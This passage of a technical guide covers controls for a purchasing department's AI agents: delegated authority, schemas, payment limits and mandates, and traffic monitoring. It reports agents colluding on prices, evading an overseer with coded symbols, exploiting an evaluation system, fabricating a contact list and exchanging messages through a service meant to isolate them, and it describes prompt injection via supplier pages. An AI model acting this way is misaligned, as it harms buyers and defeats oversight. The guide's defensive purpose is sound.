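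The negotiators can't message each other, so one can't pass a supplier's confidential price directly to another. It could still send the price to the contract agent, which might repeat it to the second negotiator. Blocking messages between two agents therefore doesn't stop them from passing information through a third. Restricting message content helps. If the contract agent may return only a clause number and a verdict of "accept", "reject" or "ask a person", it can't include the price in its reply.

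The list also becomes outdated. A new agent can't work until someone adds it, which puts pressure on staff to allow contact with every agent. Each entry should have an owner and an expiry date. The department can use the gateway's records to find and remove links that haven't been used for a month.

### Authority that narrows with each delegation

Even when agents are allowed to message each other, a request passed between them can lead to an action that the original requester has no right to take. Suppose an intern may request equipment but may not approve purchases. The intern asks for forty laptops at $1,100 each, and the intake agent passes the request on to the ordering agent. The payment service confirms that the ordering agent may spend $44,000, so the order goes through.

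This is called a **confused deputy** problem, in which a program uses its own permissions for a requester who lacks them. It happened because the payment service checked only the last agent in the chain. No one stole a key, and every message may have followed the allow-list.

The remedy is to allow only what everyone in the chain may do. Let P be the permissions of the person who made the request and A₁ to Aₖ those of the agents that handled it. The permitted actions are

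P ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ,

where ∩ means the overlap between two sets. For spending, the overlap is the lowest limit in the chain. The intern's limit is $0, so the ordering agent can't spend anything on the intern's behalf, even if its own limit is $60,000.

A manager's approval can then support a series of narrower permissions:

| Holder | Permission | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manager | Approve equipment for the laboratory | $50,000 per order | On leaving the post |
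| Orchestrator | Arrange this purchase | 40 laptops, $48,000 | Friday |
| Negotiator | Request quotations from two named suppliers | No authority to accept | Wednesday |
| Ordering agent | Place one order with the chosen supplier | 40 laptops, $44,000 | Friday, or after one use |

Each time an agent delegates, the gateway signs the requested permission only if it is no wider than the one the agent already holds. Zhang's design for budgets follows the same rule. The department has to add the original requester's identity to its messages, because A2A does not carry it.

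Narrowing alone does not stop an agent from using the same authority twice. If the orchestrator gives two sub-agents permission to spend $44,000 each, each permission is below its $48,000 limit, but together they exceed it. The gateway therefore has to reserve the amount in a shared ledger, as it does for model costs.

Very narrow permissions can also cause delays. A negotiator limited to two suppliers can't follow up a cheaper third one until someone extends its authority. The department can avoid many of these delays by giving agents wide access to public price lists but narrow authority to make commitments.

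### A fresh check before consequential actions

Permission can become outdated while the agents work. Suppose the manager approves the laptops on Monday, the finance office freezes the budget on Wednesday, and the ordering agent is ready to buy on Thursday. The agent's permission does not expire until Friday, but the order should not go ahead.

Immediately before ordering, the payment service should look up whether:

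- the manager still has authority to approve the purchase
- the budget still has enough money
- the supplier is still on the approved list
- another agent has already placed the order

It should also compare the order with what the manager approved. A program can compute a fingerprint of the supplier, item, quantity, price and delivery address, and store it with the approval. If any of these details changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the manager has to approve the new version. This protects against an agent that gradually alters an order and a hostile message that replaces the delivery address.

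The check has to happen outside the agent, because a mistaken agent could report that it had already checked. If the lookup fails, the service should refuse the order. An agent can read the stock sheet without such a check, but the delay is worthwhile before it places orders, changes payment details, sends confidential information outside the organisation, grants permissions or deletes records.

### What a purchase request must contain

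A schema is the set of fields that a structured handoff requires. For example, a free-text request might read, "Please get 40 laptops for the new lab by the start of term. The budget is approved." Converting this request to a form would leave several fields blank, although it reads as complete and an agent would probably act on it.

| Field | What the schema accepts | Value from the free text |
|---|---|---|
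| Requester | An identity in the staff directory | Missing |
| Item | A catalogue code | "Laptops", no code |
| Quantity | A whole number from 1 to 500 | 40 |
| Specification | Memory, screen size and plug type | Missing |
| Price limit | An amount and a currency | Missing |
| Cost centre | An existing budget code | Missing |
| Delivery site | An approved address | "The new lab", no address |
| Needed by | A calendar date | "Start of term", no date |
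| Approval | A reference to a signed approval | "Approved", no reference |

The gateway returns the form to the intake agent with a list of the fields to complete, and the intake agent asks the employee for the missing details. Asking at this stage can prevent an order of forty laptops with the wrong plug. With free text, a later agent might fill the gaps with plausible guesses, as the booking agent did when a request omitted the departure city.

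In a case from Cemri and colleagues, agents repeatedly failed to log in because one of them left out a detail. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had seen documentation saying that the username had to be a phone number, but it told the supervisor only that the login details were wrong. A username field that accepted only phone numbers would have rejected the email address before the first attempt.

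A schema can't check whether a correctly formatted value is the right one, so it accepts an order for 40 laptops when the employee wanted 4, or a valid budget code that belongs to another team. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the code with the requester's team or the quantity with the number of staff, but only someone who knows the laboratory can say whether it needs the laptops.

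An agent may also invent a value for a required field to get the form accepted. The schema should therefore allow "unknown", and requests containing it should go to a person. The schema should also record whether each value came from a person, a database or an agent's inference, so that an inferred budget code stands out even when it is correctly formatted.

### How many failures structured messages could prevent

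Cemri and colleagues attributed 32.3% of the failures they labelled to misalignment between agents. Another 44.2% came from system design, which includes repeated steps and unclear stopping conditions, and 23.5% from poor checking of results. Better messages would not prevent all of the misalignment failures. The largest group, 13.2 percentage points, were cases where an agent's actions did not match its own reasoning. Drifting from the task accounted for 7.4 points, failing to ask for clarification for 6.8, and withholding information for only 0.8.

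The percentages may also be out of date. The runs used GPT-4 and CodeLlama from 2023, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. A language model labelled most of the failures. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa of 0.77), but it missed about a quarter of the failures they identified.

Better models have not clearly solved the problem. According to *ToMAS*, agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even after exchanging it successfully. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures that emerge as agents deliberate over several rounds, but it examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often such discussions go wrong. The department should measure this itself, for example by counting the forms the gateway returns and the faulty orders that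 had a missing or incorrect field.

### Messages that carry hostile instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and can confuse the two. A supplier's web page or quotation may contain a sentence meant to make the agent favour that supplier, reveal a price limit or pass the sentence on to other agents. The danger is greater in a group, because an agent may give more weight to a message from another agent than to a web page, even when the message only repeats the page.

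A common precaution is to label every passage with its source, such as "supplier's text, not an instruction". The gateway should add the label, since a hostile message could contain a false one. A label is only text that the model may ignore, so it can't replace a permission check.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues tested other defences in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025). They simulated agents working towards a shared objective while an attacker used one compromised agent to corrupt the others with malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. They tried general safety instructions and "vaccination", which gives agents false memories of having handled a hostile message safely. These defences reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at cooperating, which is the "tax" in the title. The researchers did not test source labels.

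Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose, using invented figures, that it raises the chance of resisting an attack from 70% to 90% but makes agents wrongly refuse one genuine order in fifty. A department that handles 2,000 orders and faces one attack each month would delay 40 orders to improve its chance of stopping that attack by 20 percentage points. The defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than delaying 200 orders.

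Permissions can protect the most important actions without making agents suspicious of each other. The agents that read suppliers' pages should have no authority to order. They should report prices and specifications in fixed fields, and none of their free text should reach the ordering agent. A hostile page may still fool the comparison agent, but the payment service will refuse an order without a valid approval. These rules don't prevent harm from false information in the permitted fields, such as a false delivery date that makes one supplier look better than its rivals.

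*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes further defences, including software that inspects each exchange or tool call and blocks leaks of information. Another system combines verifiable identities with a shared log so an organisation can revoke a misbehaving agent's access. The survey describes it as an open problem to secure large groups of agents this way without slowing their work or assuming they are trustworthy.

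### The list of 93 contacts

A contact map can't separate agents that write to the same folder. The AI Village case began with a message, then spread to a shared file and then to the agents' memories.

The agents wanted to gather 100 people to celebrate *Resonance*, a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" only because it took o3's request to look up an invented mailing list as an instruction to create a file. The agents ran for about two hours a day, and their four-day search took roughly 32 agent-hours.

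The false list eventually led the agents to create real ones. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and its version contained the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Claude Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 later added media outlets. An agent that joined at that point would have found several files that seemed to confirm the list existed.

Deleting the original file would probably not have ended the search. The agents also held a related false belief, that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline from AI Digest, the organisation behind the project, quotes a staff member who thought that one agent had invented the responses and that all of them had then recorded the claim in memory. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* attributes the spread of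 the contact list to the agents being too ready to agree.

Such errors are hard to correct because agents' memory often leaves out the evidence. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents can often catch a mistake within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as fact.

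### Owners, write permissions and recorded origins

Every shared file and memory therefore needs an owner, a list of who may write to it and a record of where each entry came from. For the purchasing department's supplier list, the rule could work as follows:

- **Owner:** A named purchasing manager answers for the list and can withdraw an entry.
- **Write permissions:** One supplier-search agent may add entries. The other agents may read the list and propose changes.
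- **Origins:** Each entry records its author, the date, the source document and whether anyone has checked it. A summary keeps a link to the entries it draws on.

In the AI Village, a record of the file's origin would have shown that Claude Sonnet created it after o3's request and that no earlier document supported it. An ordinary program could also have reported that the file contained no contacts. The agents might have ignored both facts, as they ignored the people who corrected them, so the software should block any task that depends on an empty or unsupported file.

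Knowing where an entry came from is less useful when the entry is genuine but sets a bad example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems, and a shared library automatically published the source file of every successful submission. After one agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, the method spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged it. The library could have spread the exploit even if it had correctly recorded the author of every file.

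The owner should therefore review, before publication, any library entry that many agents will reuse. Review also delays useful entries, so the department could let agents add routine price updates immediately and hold new methods and suppliers for review.

The record of origins also makes corrections easier. When the manager withdraws a supplier, software can follow the links to every summary and memory that relied on the entry and mark those as withdrawn too. If the manager only sends a message, each agent has to find and change its own copies.

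## Limiting what agents may agree and pay outside the organisation

The purchasing department can control its own agents and files, but its suppliers decide how their agents set prices. If the suppliers' agents stop competing, the department overpays even when its own twelve agents make no mistakes. The department's agents can also lose money by accepting a bad offer or paying the wrong company. Collusion between suppliers is the harder problem, because other organisations hold most of the controls over it.

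### How two sellers can gain by not competing

Suppose two suppliers sell similar laptops that cost them $1,000 each, and each supplier's agent sets a price once a month. The table shows what they earn in a month at two possible prices.

| | B charges $1,925 | B charges $1,473 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1,925 | A earns $33,700, B earns $33,700 | A earns $11,800, B earns $36,800 |
| A charges $1,473 | A earns $36,800, B earns $11,800 | A earns $22,300, B earns $22,300 |

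Both prices come from the model market in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), multiplied by 1,000. The competitive price here is the Nash equilibrium, $1,473. When both suppliers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, $1,925, is what a single owner of both suppliers would charge.

The profits follow from the model's demand formula. With prices p₁ and p₂ in thousands of dollars, the share of 100 potential customers who buy from the first supplier is

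exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each supplier sells about 47 laptops a month at the competitive price and 36 at the monopoly price.

In any single month, the lower price earns more whatever the other supplier does. Over many months, the calculation changes. A supplier that undercuts gains $3,100 once, but if its rival then also charges $1,473 for good, it loses $11,400 in every later month. Let d be the value today of a dollar earned next month. Keeping the price high pays if

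d ≥ (36,800 − 33,700) / (36,800 − 22,300) ≈ 0.21.

If the suppliers may choose any price, the best undercut is about $1,660, which earns $41,200 and raises the threshold to 0.40. Most companies value next month's dollar at far more than 40 cents, so the high price can last. This is tacit collusion, and the agents can do it without exchanging messages, as long as each can see the other's price and react to it. On an order of forty laptops, it would cost the department an extra $18,080.

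### Pricing agents that exchange no messages

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave this way. They had two GPT-4 agents compete as sellers in a simulated market for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents couldn't message each other and didn't know that their competitor was a program.

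The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged aggressive experiments and said that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Neither version mentioned collusion, so a company could cause collusion with an instruction that looks harmless.

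Fear of a price war explains part of the result. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the next price again. Over 3,024 such tests, the price rose by an average of 0.039, equivalent to $39 on a laptop, which is a small part of the $452 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also reacted only mildly to each other. Under the first instructions, a one-dollar increase in a competitor's price was associated with an increase of about ten cents in an agent's own price in the next round.

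The current version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main findings also hold with GPT-5.2. Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1 found a weaker effect. Under the first instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

Agents can also harm buyers while bringing their owners little benefit. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two GPT-5-mini agents with long time horizons charged 57% more than the competitive price. In the laptop market, that markup would mean a price of about $2,312, well above the monopoly price. So many customers would stop buying that each supplier would earn about $23,900, only slightly more than the $22,300 it would earn by competing.

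These studies are all simulations with few sellers and constant demand. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that outcomes depend on how companies deploy their agents as well as on the model and the prompt. A company therefore can't rule out high prices by reviewing its prompt.

### What a ban on messages achieves

A ban on messages can't prevent collusion, since agents can keep prices high by watching each other, but it may make collusion harder. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* with five sellers and five buyers, mostly using GPT-4.1. In a double auction, sellers state asking prices, buyers make bids, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. The researchers ran ten sessions of 30 rounds in which sellers could message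 each other and ten in which they couldn't.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 ($86.18 to $89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 ($88.06 to $92.87) | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 ($85.15 to $87.30) | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 ($95.84 to $96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 ($95.65 to $96.55) | $450 |

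Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices. They also coordinated more, as judged by another language model that read their reasoning. The effect on what buyers paid is less certain, because the first two intervals overlap. Sellers earned less when they could send messages. Dividing total profit by profit per trade suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, so high asking prices reduced sales.

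With five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. Prices above $90 mean that sellers obtained a larger share of the gain than buyers, but don't prove that the sellers colluded.

The sellers knew that the overseer read all their messages, and their instructions said they could lose their trading licences. Once it detected clear collusion, the software limited every message to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow to suggest lower prices. Average trade prices still fell by $4.28, but the experiment combined a warning, surveillance and a near-ban on messages, so it can't show which of them worked.

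The overseer's effect disappeared when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. Prices then rose above $96 with or without the overseer. A company that bans its pricing agents from contacting competitors should therefore also check what targets it gives them.

The ban is still worth having, since a company loses little by it. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models used other means of communication to collude. The ban should also cover purchasing agents, because two companies are also colluding if their agents agree on the most they will pay.

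### Telling agents not to collude

An instruction not to collude is free to add, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, and prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. In the laptop market, the lower price would be about $1,044, and each supplier would earn roughly $2,200 a month instead of $22,300. A company would therefore have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had. The result comes from only five runs.

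The opposite result comes from a market in which firms choose how much to produce, known as Cournot competition. Firms can collude here by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other. Language model agents did this without exchanging messages in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). In that study's main case, each of two firms could make one product for 40 and the other for 50.

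Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the set-up with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. They ran it 90 times with no rules for the firms, 90 times with a written ban on collusion and market division in the firms' prompts, and 90 times with public rules that a program enforced with fines.

| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
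|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Public rules with fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. GPT-5 Mini responded strongly to a ban in one study, but in the other it either did not respond or moved in the wrong direction. The type of market may explain the difference. The obvious way for an agent to obey a ban on price collusion is to charge less. But an agent that makes one product more cheaply than its rival has a legitimate reason to concentrate on it, and may not recognise this as dividing the market.

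Garra tested a milder instruction, a warning that someone was monitoring the market. When this was added to the instructions that had produced high prices, the average price fell from the equivalent of $1,730 to $1,582, but six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Because these results vary so much, a company should include the instruction but test it on its own agents before relying on it.

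### Monitoring with penalties

The program in *Institutional AI* measured how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. When these measures passed set limits, it issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms could read the rules, see their status each round and earn relief from penalties by changing their behaviour.

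For a penalty to deter collusion, its expected cost has to match the gain. With p as the probability of a penalty, S as its size and G as the extra profit from colluding, the condition is

p × S ≥ G.

In the laptop market, G is $11,400 a month. A fine of 35% of the $33,700 profit would be $11,795, which deters only if the monitor catches about 97% of cases. With a 75% fine, the monitor would need to catch about 45%.

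Severe collusion fell sharply, from 50% to 5.6%, and the average collusion score fell in all six combinations of models. But the program fined firms for specialisation and dominance, the same two measures used in the collusion score. Firms could therefore lower their score by spreading production to avoid fines, even if buyers paid no less. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

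Prices don't always rise when firms divide a market. In the 2024 study, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. Competing firms would make about 47 and 27 units, at a price of about 63. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the original experiments often settled near 80 and 5 units, which gives a price of 57.50. Buyers would pay less than under competition, at least until the dominant firm cut production.

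Garra tested a penalty, applied by software, that reduced a seller's profit according to how far and how long it had charged more than the competitive price. The agents saw only the lower profit, and Garra found no clear sign that they recognised it as a penalty. The average price fell from $1,730 to $1,508 in laptop terms, and three of seven runs ended above the competitive level, compared with all seven without a penalty. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few runs.

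Garra could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, but nobody has that formula for a real market. A marketplace operator under federated governance could still watch for prices that move together and investigate before fining anyone. It would also have to track how often it penalised honest sellers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded at least one warning, fine or other measure in 81 of their 90 governed runs, so investigations could take up a lot of time.

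### What a buyer can do about suppliers' agents

The purchasing department can choose how many suppliers to ask and what to tell them, though it can't fine them. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers and ran each arrangement ten times, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
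| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Two agents, one unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and an older learning program | 2% to 8% |

A third quotation may therefore not be enough. In Garra's experiment, by contrast, adding a third seller pushed prices below the competitive benchmark in all 14 runs. The two results are compatible because Garra's third seller set random prices around the old competitive level and ignored the other sellers, while the third agent in the other study went along with the others. The department should look for suppliers that set prices independently, such as those that use a fixed price list. Five quotations from similar agents also seem safer than three, if they come from five real companies.

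Running agents on different models doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. A larger model paired with a smaller one kept prices almost as high as two models of equal size did, with the smaller following the larger. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

The department should keep quotations confidential. A negotiator often gets a discount by telling one supplier what another has offered, and that may be worthwhile for a single large order. But if the department does this every month, it gives the suppliers' agents the information they need to match each other's prices.

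### Who answers for an agent's prices

Competition law deals most easily with agreements between companies, but there may be no agreement when agents merely react to each other. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases could be very difficult to prosecute because the businesses might not know what strategy their software had learned.

US officials have nevertheless indicated that ignorance is a poor defence. According to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Department of Justice's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He added that a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Investigators are likely to ask companies about this, although a speech doesn't change the law.

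The department also reached a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues describe the settlement as aimed at the use of competitors' non-public information. A company can likewise keep such data from its own pricing agents. It should also record each agent's instructions, data and price changes, and name an employee who can explain and overrule those changes.

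An organisation can't rely on an agent's own assurance that it won't collude. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't lead a seller into collusion, but GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the researchers' experiments.

### Ceilings on payments and commitments

A purchasing agent needs authority to deal with suppliers, but the department can limit the harm it does with that authority. If the only rule is a $100 limit on each payment, the agent can still spend $5,000 in 50 payments, with no limit on how many more it makes. The payment service therefore also needs a limit on total spending that counts payments by all agents.

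An agent with a daily limit of $500 can also spend $1,000 in a short time, because it could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Limiting spending over any 24-hour period prevents this. Limiting the total for each supplier and each purchase request makes it harder to split one order into many small ones.

The limits should apply to commitments as well as payments. An agent that accepts a three-year contract may pay nothing that day, but the department owes the money. The software should count the contract's full value against the limit when the agent accepts it. It also has to treat an emailed "we accept" as a commitment, so negotiating agents should send acceptances only through a form that the software checks.

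Suppose the department allows $100 per purchase and $500 in any 24 hours without approval, and sends anything larger to a person. The rules would work as follows:

| Proposed commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| $80 of cables from an approved supplier | The order goes ahead |
| The same cables from an unknown supplier | The software refuses the order |
| A sixth $100 purchase within 24 hours | A person decides, because the total would reach $600 |
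| Software at $90 a month for three years | A person decides, because the contract is worth $3,240 |
| Forty laptops for $44,000 | A person decides |
| A $60 purchase under an authority that expired yesterday | The software refuses the order |

The approval threshold also affects how carefully people read requests. If 60 of the department's 100 daily orders exceed $100 and each takes two minutes to review, a $100 threshold requires two hours of reviewing a day. If only eight exceed $1,000, raising the threshold to $1,000 cuts this to 16 minutes. The higher threshold may be safer if it gives reviewers time to check the supplier, the total cost and the cancellation terms, but any increase in the limit on the daily total should stay within what the department can afford to lose.

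### Signed payment mandates

A supplier or bank also needs evidence that an agent had permission to buy. One standard for this is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a person or company has approved. In the first version of the protocol, the laptop order would work like this:

1. The manager signs an intent mandate, which allows the agent to buy forty laptops for at most $44,000 by Friday.
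2. The supplier signs a cart that lists the exact laptops, price and delivery terms.
3. If the manager is present, the manager signs a cart mandate for that purchase. Otherwise, the agent may accept a cart that fits the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

The signatures show that the key holders approved these terms and that nobody has altered them since. If the supplier later charges $46,000, the department can prove that it agreed to less. A bank can also tell an agent's purchase from an ordinary one and apply stricter checks.

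A valid mandate doesn't show that the purchase was sensible. The suppliers may have colluded, or a hostile product page may have steered the agent towards a worse laptop within the permitted price. The signature also verifies if the key was stolen or a manager approved the cart without reading it. An intent mandate for "good laptops at a fair price" is little use, because software can't check either condition.

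A signature on a mandate doesn't show how many payments have been made under it, so the payment service still has to record each use, reject expired or withdrawn mandates, and apply the department's limit on total spending.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

Mandates and ceilings need software that compares each proposed action with the rules. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, built such software and tested it on an agent that sells goods. It can approve, revise or block each proposal, or pass it to a higher authority, and only the result reaches the buyer.

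The seller faced 50 difficult buyers that a language model had invented based on real bargaining. Some demanded very low prices or wasted time. Others tried to get bank details or an unauthorised refund. The seller's minimum price was $90, the buyer's maximum was $120, and each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

With GPT-5.4 and no control, the seller reached an agreement in 94% of negotiations but broke no rule in only 12%. With the control layer, 96% ended in a valid agreement and no violation reached a buyer. A count of agreements would have made the uncontrolled agent look almost as good. A separate comparison shows which parts of the control mattered:

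| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Full check that only permits or blocks | 0% | 62% | 8.4 |
| Full control layer without revision | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Putting the rules in the prompt didn't help. A minimum price prevented many violations but not others, such as disclosing private information. Blocking every forbidden action kept the seller within the rules, but many negotiations then ended without a deal. Most of these reached a deal when the software revised forbidden actions instead of blocking them. For example, if the agent offered $85, the software changed the offer to $90 and the conversation continued.

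Even with no violations in 50 negotiations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6%. The buyers were also synthetic, and the software knew the exact price limits. It would be less reliable with a rule that requires more judgement, such as "make no unreasonable promises".

The control layer may also have reduced the seller's profit. The average reward, which is mainly the margin above $90, fell from 26.95 to 18.39 with GPT-5.4 and from 22.71 to 18.24 with Gemini-3.1, but rose from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen-3.5. Shi and colleagues argue that the figures without the layer include gains from deals that broke the rules, though the averages alone don't show whether this is true. The researchers also acknowledge that the layer does slightly worse in some markets where buyer and seller have little room to agree.

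Revising every excessive offer to the same amount can also reveal the limit. If the purchasing department's software always lowered such offers to $1,100, a supplier's agent could learn to hold out for that amount. Shi and colleagues didn't test buyers that exploit this. The department could instead have its software repeat the last permitted offer and refer the negotiation to a person if the supplier refuses. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, because its "escalations" were automatic rewrites and no person took part.

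## Watching agent traffic and stopping it

A limit on each order does not stop a fault that keeps opening new orders. Suppose the stock agent misreads its sheet and reports the same shortage once a minute. Each report opens an order that takes the usual 16 messages and costs the usual 80 cents before the payment service finds that the goods are already on their way. The fault shows only in the total number of orders, which is 60 an hour too high.

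### What to record for each message

The gateway handles every message, so it can write a record for each one.

| Field | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October, 10:42:07 | Bursts, and the order of events |
| Sender and recipient | Stock agent to orchestrator | Pairs with unusual traffic |
| Run | Order 20418 | The cost of the whole order |
| Parent task | "Check stock", assigned by the orchestrator | The agent that started a chain of work |
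| Type and result | Stock report, delivered | Refused messages and retries |
| Tokens and cost | 6,200 read, 480 written, 3.4 cents | Spending that produces nothing |

Logging only messages leaves gaps, because an agent can spend money without contacting anyone. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) therefore also logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every use of a tool. Reid and colleagues recommend recording what the recipient inferred from a message. If a request says "the new lab" and the ordering agent wrongly takes that to mean Building 4, this record shows where the address came from.

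The department should use one log format for all its agents. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that agent frameworks log in different formats and may not record who contacted whom. An investigator may then have to reconstruct the contacts from the messages.

AWS recommends keeping complete records of security-critical operations and a sample of routine ones. The department is small enough to keep everything, because 1,600 messages a day at about 2.5 kilobytes each take up 4 megabytes, or roughly one gigabyte a year. Confidentiality is a bigger concern than storage, since the messages contain suppliers' prices. Few people should have access to the full text, and no agent should be able to change the records.

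### Measures that cover the whole group

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* lists five things to measure: message rates between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents contact each other. AWS also warns that many teams monitor only their servers and the health of individual agents. In the false-shortage example, those checks would find nothing wrong, because every agent responds quickly and without errors.

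Monitoring the message rate for each pair of agents is more informative than monitoring only the total. If two agents that normally exchange 4 messages an hour exchange 40, the department's total rises only from 200 to 236, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary busy hour.

An agent's first attempt to message another agent is worth an alert, even when the gateway blocks it. A negotiator that tries to message the ordering agent may have a faulty instruction, or a supplier's text may have misled it. The department should also check permitted links that come into use after months without traffic.

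Gradual changes in who contacts whom are harder to notice. Suppose 11 of every 16 messages normally involve the orchestrator, and over a month this falls to 6 because the negotiators settle more questions with the contract agent. The allow-list permits every message, but the orchestrator now assigns work with less information about the order in its history. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes checking whole paths as well as individual agents and links. A path check could find a confidential price that reaches a second negotiator through the contract agent.

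The department can detect spending without progress by dividing its costs by the number of completed orders. In a normal hour the agents spend $10 on 12.5 orders, or 80 cents each. If they spend the same $10 but complete only two orders, each order costs $5, and an alarm on total spending would not go off. The count of completed orders should come from the payment service, since an agent stuck in a loop may well report that it is making progress.

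Software can also learn what normal traffic looks like. Solomon and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the logs of ordinary runs, using both operating figures and the text that agents wrote. The software flags any new log that the network reproduces badly. The method detected a range of failures in seven test applications, but it does not focus on whether the agents' final answer is correct. For fifteen permitted pairs, simple counts are a better start because staff can see why an alarm went off.

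### Channels that bypass the gateway

All these measures depend on the traffic passing through a monitored system. In July 2026, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An organisation that forbids its agents to communicate therefore has to check that the rule holds on every system they share.

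The purchasing department can start by listing which agents can read from and write to each system. Suppose all twelve agents can read a shared folder and six can write to it. The folder connects every pair that includes at least one writer, which is 51 of the 66 possible pairs. The allow-list permits only 15, so the folder connects at least 36 pairs that nobody approved. The department should remove access that agents don't need and record how they use the rest.

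### Working out an alarm threshold

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of normal data as a baseline, then setting a warning at two standard deviations above the average and a critical alarm at three. Standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from the average.

For each order, the orchestrator normally sends the stock agent one request and receives one reply. With 100 orders in an eight-hour day, they exchange 25 messages an hour. If the hourly count in the records has a standard deviation of 7, the warning threshold is 25 + 2 × 7 = 39 messages in the past hour, and the critical threshold is 25 + 3 × 7 = 46.

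Each false order also adds two messages between this pair, so the hourly count is about 25 + 2t, where t is the number of minutes since the fault began. The false orders cost 80 cents a minute.

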